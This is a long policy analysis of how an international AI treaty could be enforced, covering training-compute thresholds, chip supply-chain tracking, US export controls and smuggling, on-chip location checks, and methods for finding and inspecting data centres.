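California's lawmakers wanted a threshold that would cover the most advanced models without burdening companies that train less advanced ones. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computation used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. A legislature can raise the threshold in response, whereas a treaty meant to prevent a particular danger would have to lower it.

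Governments can revise their own laws fairly easily. The European Commission must update its threshold when technology makes that necessary, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions every year from January 2027. Under a treaty, rival states would have to agree on each change, and a state that had just bought many chips might not want to. They could agree on a schedule of reductions at the start, but they would have little idea how steep to make it because estimates range from threefold to twentyfold a year.

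### Capability gained after the main training run

A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it reason at length before answering, or produce many attempts and choose the best. This uses more computation during inference, when the model is running, but no more during training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10²⁴ in one that can think for longer. Compute thresholds in current law do not account for inference.

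Inference is hard to limit because a dangerous use may need little computation. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on one takes. The 70-billion-parameter model could write ten million tokens, the length of a hundred novels, for about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the computation used to train it. If that many tokens were enough to find a serious flaw in a bank's software, no plausible limit on computation would prevent it. Doing the same for millions of users would need a large data centre, so inference is easier to notice when a company sells it widely than when a small group uses it for one attack.

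The world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, is also growing faster than its raw computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* reported that agent capacity had grown by a factor of 4.6 over a year, and computing power by a factor of 2.6.

Regulators could monitor models in use as well as in training. Ansari assessed 20 ways of doing so and found that companies already use the basic technology for 15 of them. None would be adequate against a capable state running the model itself, which is the case that matters most for a treaty between rivals.

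Post-training is easier to bring under a threshold because it is still training. California counts post-training towards the original run's total, and Scher and colleagues would ban more than 10²³ FLOP of it. The EU is more permissive towards companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it could use almost 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP without taking on those duties, about 20 times Scher and colleagues' limit.

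Even a low limit could permit large gains. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho estimates that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. It is also hard to see how an inspector would tell a forbidden round of post-training from ordinary use of a model, since the chips spend much of their time generating text in both cases.

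### When the model is free to download

A compute threshold applies to whoever trains a model, but does little to constrain people who obtain it later. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones.

A lag of three months leaves governments very little time to act on a warning. If a closed model could help an amateur make a pathogen, a similar model might be free to download three months later. Governments would have to respond to the first sign of trouble at the company that developed the closed model, and also persuade every country with a strong open-weight developer to do the same.

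The EU exempts developers of open-weight models from certain paperwork unless the model poses a systemic risk. This exception may discourage careless releases, but it doesn't help once a model is out. A ban on large training runs would be more effective because it would prevent the model from being created, but it would not affect models that people have already downloaded. Someone could keep improving those with small amounts of post-training on hardware that inspectors weren't monitoring.

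### A first filter or a final limit

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. According to Ansari, she argues that they are short-sighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and can run in either direction, and because what a model can do depends partly on how people use it after training. The past two years mostly support her argument. GPT-5 is one example of a more capable model trained with less compute, and reasoning models have made inference far more important.

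In a 2024 paper, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Officials would then test those models to decide what precautions they need. On this view, a threshold that catches some harmless models is a minor problem, since their developers lose only the time the tests take. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold is a bigger problem, which is presumably why the EU lets the Commission designate smaller models by name.

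More recent work has narrowed the disagreement. Ansari, who calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient, reports that in the 2025–26 literature even writers sympathetic to thresholds want them used alongside capability tests and monitoring after release. Ansari also notes that the most detailed method for measuring training compute under the EU's law deliberately excludes inference. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states and the EU now agree fairly well on what a frontier developer should do, such as assess risks and publish a safety plan, but still disagree about which models the rules should cover.

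A compute threshold holds up quite well against Hooker's criticism when it is used as a filter. A treaty that bans training above a fixed threshold is much more vulnerable, because no later test would correct misclassifications. It would ban a harmless medical model above the threshold and allow a dangerous model below it. Scher and colleagues partly address this by requiring officials to monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and by restricting research that would make small runs more powerful. It is doubtful that governments could enforce the research restriction, but without it the threshold would probably not stay effective for long.

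A ban also gives up the advantage that first attracted regulators to thresholds, which is having few companies to monitor. Only a handful can do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but many more could get 1,000 chips for a month, which is enough for 10²⁴, and about ten chips would reach 10²² in the same time. A government that wanted the safety of a low limit would have to monitor universities and ordinary businesses.

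### Small models and weapons

Some dangerous models need little computation because they do only one thing. A model that designs proteins does not have to write essays or solve equations, so it can be far smaller than a chatbot with the same knowledge of biology. Biden's executive order dealt with this by setting the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold. A treaty could do the same, but negotiators would have to identify each dangerous speciality in advance.

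Military targeting models can be even smaller. An army could adapt a standard image-recognition network from the mid-2010s to recognise tanks. Training such a network takes a few times 10¹⁸ FLOP, or a few hours on one H100. This is thousands of times below even the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. Engineers also have good reason to keep a drone's model small, because it has to run on a small, light chip. A compute threshold low enough to cover this work would also affect most of the civilian economy.

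Large models do have military uses, such as analysing intelligence or planning cyberattacks, and a limit on training would affect those.

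## Tracking and restricting AI chips

A limit on training is hard to enforce if a country can own thousands of chips that nobody else knows about. Rivals would need to know roughly where the world's AI chips are, and it is easiest to start counting at the factory because very few companies can make them. US export controls on China are unilateral rather than part of a treaty, but they are the only large test so far of whether a government can control where AI chips go.

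### From the factory to the rack

An AI chip starts as a design by a company such as Nvidia, which owns no chip factories. A factory then uses light to print the circuits onto a silicon wafer. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that use it. Koopmanschap and Barten list other steps that depend on one or a few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit, and no other company can yet do this on a comparable scale.

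An inspector could count EUV machines as ASML delivers them, memory as it leaves the three companies that make it, and finished chips at TSMC, then compare the counts. If the memory makers had shipped enough for a million chips but TSMC reported packaging 800,000, the inspector would need to find out why.

Chips are harder to count after packaging, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro build them into servers and sell these to customers in many countries, including resellers. The final buyer installs the servers in racks and may later sell them or rent them out.

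Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new chip from fabrication to a monitored data centre. Governments would refuse transfers outside this system by default, and would halt production at any factory they could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today because nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips. But they assessed only the system's technical feasibility and set aside law, commerce and sovereignty, which probably pose most of the difficulty. They also did not cover consumer graphics cards.

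Tracking new chips also does nothing about the ones already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, and listed 1.12 million under China and 3.36 million under other owners, some of them unknown. One per cent of that last group is about 34,000 chips, and about 1,000 chips could reach the training limit proposed by Scher and colleagues within a month.

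Front companies can get restricted chips made for them directly by the manufacturer. In 2024 analysts found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. A few months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Factories must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise or the designer has approval.

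### How far chips resemble fissile material

Fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium, is the hardest part of a nuclear bomb to obtain, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of it and sends inspectors to check them. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent. Developers need many of them to train a frontier model, only a few plants can make them, and smugglers have to move them physically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) describes proposals for a chip registry modelled on nuclear accounting and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

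The comparison with nuclear material is weaker for deciding how much is dangerous. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure has stayed the same for decades because it depends on physics. The number of chips needed for a given AI capability falls several-fold every year, so a stock of chips too small to worry about today may be worth hiding in three years.

Chips are also far more widespread than plutonium. Shopping sites, hospitals and banks use millions of AI chips, whereas few countries have any ordinary use for plutonium. A crate of servers doesn't give off radiation that a detector can pick up at a border, as plutonium does. Chips can also be used over the internet, so a company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia.

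Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because most data centres replace them within several years, while plutonium stays usable for a very long time. A government that controlled new chip production would therefore gradually gain control of most of the useful stock, though better algorithms would keep some old chips dangerous for longer.

### Registries, location checks and off-switches

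Treaty proposals often mention controls that would make a chip report its location, record how much computation it does or stop on command. Ansari rated 20 such controls on a four-point scale of readiness. "Currently deployable" controls exist at least as working prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to development.

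| Control | What it would do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Restrict who may buy chips | Currently deployable |
| Registry | Give each chip an identity and record its owner and site | Near-term |
| Location check | Time the chip's replies to known servers | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| On-chip metering | Count the operations a chip performs | Requires R&D |
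| Expiring licence or off-switch | Slow or stop the chip unless someone renews its permission | Requires R&D |
| Joint approval | Let a large training run start only if several parties sign | Speculative |
| Limits on links between chips | Stop owners from joining chips into large clusters | Speculative when built into the chip |

A chip registry is mostly an administrative task, but its records can be false. Customs data can already help show when chips have passed through an unlikely country. Researchers are also studying ways to identify a chip by its tiny physical irregularities, which would make it harder to swap one chip for another.

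A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no further away than *c* × *t*/2, where *c* is about 300,000 km a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting its secret key and answering from somewhere closer to the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

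Such checks have begun. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and communication delays to check whether they are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia will also send people to check in person (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). In-person checks are useful because a smuggler can disconnect a server, and software cannot tell a stolen chip from one that is switched off. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required location checks for exported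 AI chips within six months of becoming law.

Expiring licences would go further than location checks. In the most detailed design, thousands of small security circuits are spread across the chip, each controlling something the chip needs in order to work. Each circuit has an allowance that runs down with use, and the chip fails unless an authority renews it with a new signed licence. Ten thousand of these circuits, at 40,000 transistors each, would use only 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. A less severe version would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed instead of disabling it. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but nobody has shown that a licence lock would withstand a government with a well-equipped laboratory.

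On-chip metering has the same weakness. An H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's basic software. A more secure design routes all the chip's traffic through a second processor in a sealed case. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

Ansari argues that these devices need not be impossible to break. Nuclear inspectors assume only that they will notice a broken seal. This is a sensible standard for a treaty, but it still requires someone to visit the chips and check the seals.

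The bigger problem may be how long the devices would take to develop and deploy. Ansari cites one estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the world's chips have them. A government that started now would have a useful system between about 2032 and 2034. Any treaty before then would have to rely on paperwork, location checks and inspectors.

### Four years of American export controls

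The first American controls, in October 2022, covered advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The stated aim was to protect national security, mainly by denying China computing power for weapons and intelligence work.

Policy has changed direction several times since. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to license chip exports worldwide, with different treatment for different groups of countries, and to control the parameters of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It had stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to fit the earlier limits, in April, and it let them resume in July. After meeting Xi later that year, Trump said he would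 allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that promise into effect in January. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse such exports, but now it would consider each application. The conditions resembled parts of a treaty. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold to US customers, an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

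In July 2026 a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government's case-by-case approval of imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). About 600,000 H200s, enough to carry out six training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because China would not approve large-scale imports. Nvidia had probably not yet counted most of them as sales, since $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 a chip.

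### The rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies

Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad that they could not legally import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close that gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos.

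It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though American companies there are mostly exempt. Nvidia reportedly told server makers to suspend shipments to the four Asian countries (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores

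1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

and the limit works out at about 760 H100s. At the speeds assumed in the previous section, that many chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP of training in a little over five weeks, but would take more than a year to reach 10²⁵. The rule therefore allows Chinese companies to rent enough for modest models but not for frontier ones.

BIS counts data centres together if they are linked and work as one. A company could still rent from several unconnected centres, perhaps through subsidiaries whose ownership is hidden. Training one model across those centres would be slow and awkward, but running many copies of a finished model would not. Exporters and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers, so much of the enforcement depends on companies that would lose money if they found a violation.

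### Smuggling and the effect on Chinese laboratories

The smuggling of AI chips into China is no longer seriously disputed. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that House investigators had questioned him for 11 hours that week, partly about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips, and that he defended Nvidia by saying it had not known.

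The amount smuggled is much less certain. In a 2025 paper for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle figure would be a small share of the world's supply, but a laboratory with all 140,000 chips in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks. Smuggled chips are more likely to be scattered among many buyers, which makes them less useful for training and harder to find.

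These leaks matter more for a treaty than for an embargo. An embargo that raises prices and causes delays can work quite well even if a tenth of the chips get through, but a treaty that bans dangerous training might fail if a single large cluster escaped its controls.

There is reasonable evidence that the controls have hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies have also gone to the trouble of renting chips across south-east Asia. But after four years of controls, the best Chinese open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones. With more chips, Chinese laboratories might have caught up completely, but they may also have become better at using the ones they have. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the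 controls, and frequent policy changes make it harder to estimate.

### Do the controls make a treaty easier or harder?

Supporters think the controls allow more time for safety research and diplomacy, and give the United States something to trade. As an example of such leverage, they can point to the H200 chip, which Trump offered to sell after meeting Xi. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who sees "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" in the controls and thinks they have mostly stopped the best chips from spreading.

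The argument about time is stronger than the one about leverage. Chips are useful in bargaining only if China wants them, and in 2026 Beijing held back hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies were waiting for. American promises of access are also less credible after so many reversals, because Chinese leaders have to expect that the next administration, or the same one a few months later, will withdraw them.

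Critics say that the controls push China to build its own supply chain. Huang made the commercial version of this argument, calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia gains if people believe him, but his argument could still be right. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips were already taking over the home market when the first H200s arrived. Chinese factories make AI processors for Huawei with older lithography machines, so ASML's monopoly on EUV machines slows China but does not stop it.

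AI chips are easy to count because their production depends on a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. If China built its own supply chain, inspectors could no longer rely mainly on those companies' records. They would have to enter Chinese factories, which Beijing might refuse for the usual reasons states refuse inspections. The devices described above are unlikely to be ready before the early 2030s, and by then China may be making large numbers of chips that lack them.

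Critics probably overstate how much the controls have spurred China's chip industry. China set itself targets for making its own chips long before 2022, and it was unlikely to abandon them just because Nvidia was willing to sell. But a ban on selling chips to China does guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, while controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder for those companies to meet the demand. A government that cared most about keeping production concentrated might therefore restrict the equipment strictly and allow more chip sales. That would give Chinese laboratories more computing power now, which is what supporters of the controls most want to avoid.

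The critics' point about trust is harder to answer. Under a treaty, China would have to accept location checks and perhaps expiring licences on its chips, and the United States is now introducing the same kind of location check to enforce an embargo against it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. According to PostToday's Thai report *NVIDIA เตรียมปรับข้อบังคับชิป พร้อมติดตามตำแหน่งจากระยะไกล* (2026), the company is now preparing a remote shut-off. If that is right, Chinese officials will feel their suspicion was justified.

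Engineers have suggested publishing the designs of the security circuits so that anyone can check them, and requiring several governments to approve a licence together. Open designs would help, but China would still have to trust that the factory had followed them. Joint control is harder because a country could use a veto over shutdowns to protect its own violation, but if it had no veto, the others could shut down its chips without its consent.

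An embargo also makes chips harder to count later, because smuggled chips don't leave the record that legal sales do, and the companies that buy them have a strong reason to hide them, even from their own government. If the United States and China ever agreed on a registry, they would probably have to offer an amnesty for illegally imported chips, or many owners would never declare them.

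## Finding data centres and checking what they run

A registry of AI chips would list only the chips that owners declared and would not show what they were used for. Treaty inspectors would have to search for undeclared data centres and confirm that the declared ones were running what their owners said. Because a state that wanted to cheat would pick whichever check was easier to beat, the whole system is only about as reliable as its weakest part, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

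### Spotting a data centre from outside

The biggest AI data centres are easy to spot. The computing equipment at the 96 sites Epoch AI had catalogued by November 2026 can draw 15.1 GW in total, more than New York City uses at its peak. The largest site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, accounts for just over 1 GW. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts recognise a modern AI data centre in satellite images by its fan-topped cooling units, row of backup generators and electrical substation.

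Counting the fans on a data centre's cooling equipment gives a fair estimate of how much power the computers inside can use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But the method gave an implausible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, because the analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

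Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that detection falls off sharply below that. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling for a 1 MW site looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and at 0.1 MW it looks like the air conditioning on nearly half of American commercial buildings.

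The 10 MW figure comes from a single study with a tiny sample. Joshua Clymer built a program to pick out data centres in satellite images, and it recognised every one above 10 MW and missed all four below. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the study doesn't show whether the program can detect sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than they publish.

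Finding a data centre is also easier than telling what kind it is. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider satellite surveillance ready to use within a year but doubt that it can distinguish AI data centres from others. Infrared cameras can at least help show whether a site is running, because a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night.

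When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30 to 79 per cent). The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the first figure counts chips while the second measures capacity, and a new chip adds far more capacity than an old one.

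Neither figure is good evidence of how well inspectors would do against a hostile state. Epoch AI relies heavily on building permits, air-quality permits for diesel generators and company announcements, and most of its sites are in the United States. A government hiding a data centre would be unlikely to publish these documents. On the other hand, Epoch AI has no spies and has concentrated on large sites.

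Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that perhaps a million chips have no traceable owner, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit is worrying because it is close to the capacity of the most powerful known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. The untraced chips are probably scattered among many owners, but deliberate concealment lowers the odds of detecting a site of any size. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden site of more than 10 MW, though they think 100 MW would be difficult to hide.

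Electricity records can narrow the search if local power companies cooperate. Data centres use power steadily around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cold stores also run continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to plausibly visit. Above 0.1 MW the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary American businesses also use about 0.1 MW. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kWh a day, or 150 kW on average. A power company would have no reason to notice a load of that size.

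A treaty could make the search easier by forbidding states to hide their data centres from satellites, as the INF Treaty did for missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 33 treaties and found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, such as satellites, and seven against concealment, all in agreements between two parties. The United States and China could copy these clauses fairly directly, but a worldwide treaty that included them would be the first.

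### What a small site can train

Whether satellites are good enough depends on how much training a treaty allows. In a real training run an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a thousand of them do 4 × 10¹⁷. To reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, they need

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 29 days. A site with 1,000 H100s draws roughly 1 MW, a tenth of what satellites can reliably find.

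| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |

Satellites look quite useful for enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. A site small enough to escape them would need more than nine months to exceed the limit, and other evidence might reveal it in that time. Satellites are close to useless for enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a violator could exceed it within a month in a building that looks like a supermarket. The people who most want a treaty tend to want this lower limit.

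Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the treaty began, if they could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. No new chips could then reach hidden sites. The old chips would still matter, and better algorithms would make them more useful each year until they wore out. But searching for a stock of chips that could only shrink would be more manageable than searching indefinitely.

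### Training spread over several sites

All these figures assume that a training run happens in one place. That used to be a safe assumption, because the chips in an ordinary run exchange results at every step and need extremely fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites average their copies, which greatly reduces the data they must send. The averaging is imperfect, so the run wastes some computation, and it wastes more as the number of sites grows.

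Companies have an innocent reason to spread a training run across several data centres, since a single power grid may not be able to supply one as large as they want. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an assessment by Sevilla and Troynikov, who judged it feasible to join 23 large data centres with 4,800 km of optical fibre. Satellites could still detect all 23. However, Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed the proposed training limits by using sites that are each too small to require registration.

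Distributed training makes the size of a data centre a less reliable guide to the size of a violation. Suppose ten declared sites each report 2 × 10²³ FLOP of training in a month. Each is well under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but if all ten were training one model, together they used twice the permitted amount. Inspectors would have to add up work across sites, companies and perhaps countries, and then show that it belonged to the same run. Daley treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, which more satellites would not solve. Rahman similarly warns that finding one site may not prove that it was part of something larger.

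The best responses do not depend on spotting buildings. Rahman recommends tracking chips, examining company accounts and protecting whistleblowers. Rahman would also make owners register any cluster with a lot of memory, even a slow one, because each site needs enough memory to hold its share of the model. Baker and colleagues also think following chips from owner to owner would work even if a developer split a run across many sites. These measures should raise the chance of catching a violator, but they make a treaty with a low training limit depend heavily on the chip registry.

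### What inspectors could learn inside

Once a state has declared a data centre, its treaty partners may want to confirm many things about it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) mentions the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer carried out, and how people use the finished model. The most familiar way to check is to send inspectors to the site.

Governments could start inspecting data centres almost immediately. Inspectors could count the servers, compare them with the registry, and check that nobody had moved any since the last visit. They could also visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. Most data centres already have security cameras, and inspectors could add sealed ones of their own.

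None of this would show what the chips were computing, because a server looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. Inspectors at Soviet missile bases under the INF Treaty had a detector that could distinguish the banned SS-20 from the legal SS-25 by the neutrons that the warheads gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the device and notes that nothing comparable exists for AI.

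Staffing could also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would struggle to keep people who could judge whether a training run was suspicious. It would have less trouble hiring people to count servers and check seals, which may be a good reason to base the rules on things that can be counted.

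Koopmanschap and Barten rely on shutdown as a blunt last resort. If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner switches the chips off and the inspectors check that they stay off. This would certainly work, but governments would not tolerate it often when businesses and hospitals depended on the same data centre. Researchers are developing measuring tools that are meant to make shutdowns unnecessary.

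### Measuring power and network traffic

A declared training run should take a predictable amount of time and electricity. If the chips use more power or time than the declared work needs, they may also be doing something else. Inspectors could check this with sensors on the servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates rough power monitoring as ready to use, though nobody has published how often it raises false alarms.

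A strict limit needs precise monitoring. Over a month, 10,000 H100s can do about 10²⁵ FLOP, so an accounting error of 10 per cent could hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. At a site with a million H100s, an error of 0.1 per cent could hide the same run. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors suit rules that allow a fairly large margin of error. A small margin might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

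Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic. They expect monitoring of declared sites to keep working well as the limit falls, because inspectors would monitor each chip. But that assumes someone has already built and installed the sensors. If a building has only one meter, a lower limit makes cheating easier to hide inside a declared site as well as outside it.

Software can also be used to infer what kind of work a cluster is doing from its power use, network traffic and memory activity. In tests it identified AI training correctly 95 per cent of the time across ten types of model. At that rate, an inspectorate that checked 1,000 jobs a day would misjudge about 50 of them, and each mistake could become a diplomatic incident. The owners in these tests were not trying to hide what they were running. The software is useful for a company policing its own customers, but nobody has shown that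 it would work against a government.

Network taps would give inspectors more evidence by copying a random sample of the data passing between servers, which inspectors could compare with what the declared work should have produced. Getting both governments to trust the device is difficult, because the inspected state will worry that it is a spying tool and the other state will worry that its rival has tampered with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record traffic without requiring both sides to trust the same processor.

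That design is still a schematic. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper published by MIRI, proposes a complete system, built around such taps, that engineers could fit quickly to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues think the most thorough taps would be harder to fit, because some of the traffic between AI chips runs through proprietary hardware that manufacturers would have to redesign. Taps placed further from the chips would capture less. The owner would also have to share the keys to any encrypted traffic, which could make it easier to steal from the data centre.

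### Rerunning a sample of the work

Inspectors could check what chips have run by repeating some of the work and comparing the results. Yonadav Shavit worked out how a treaty might use this method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including the data, the code and the parameters at regular intervals. Inspectors would later collect some snapshots, ask the developer to show which run each came from, and retrain the model over a few short stretches. If the developer's record was true, the results should nearly match the originals.

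Inspectors would not need to repeat much. If a fraction *f* of the record is false and they check *n* stretches at random, their chance of finding at least one false stretch is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the training record were false, checking 60 stretches of it would find at least one false stretch about 95 per cent of the time. If the record had 10,000 stretches, that would mean repeating only 0.6 per cent of the training.

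This calculation assumes that inspectors can always recognise a false stretch. But two honest runs can differ slightly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so inspectors must accept a near match. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might invent a record that passed the test without having done the work, and that researchers need further tests to detect this. Rerunning declared work also cannot reveal work that the developer left out, so inspectors would still need the power sensors or the taps.

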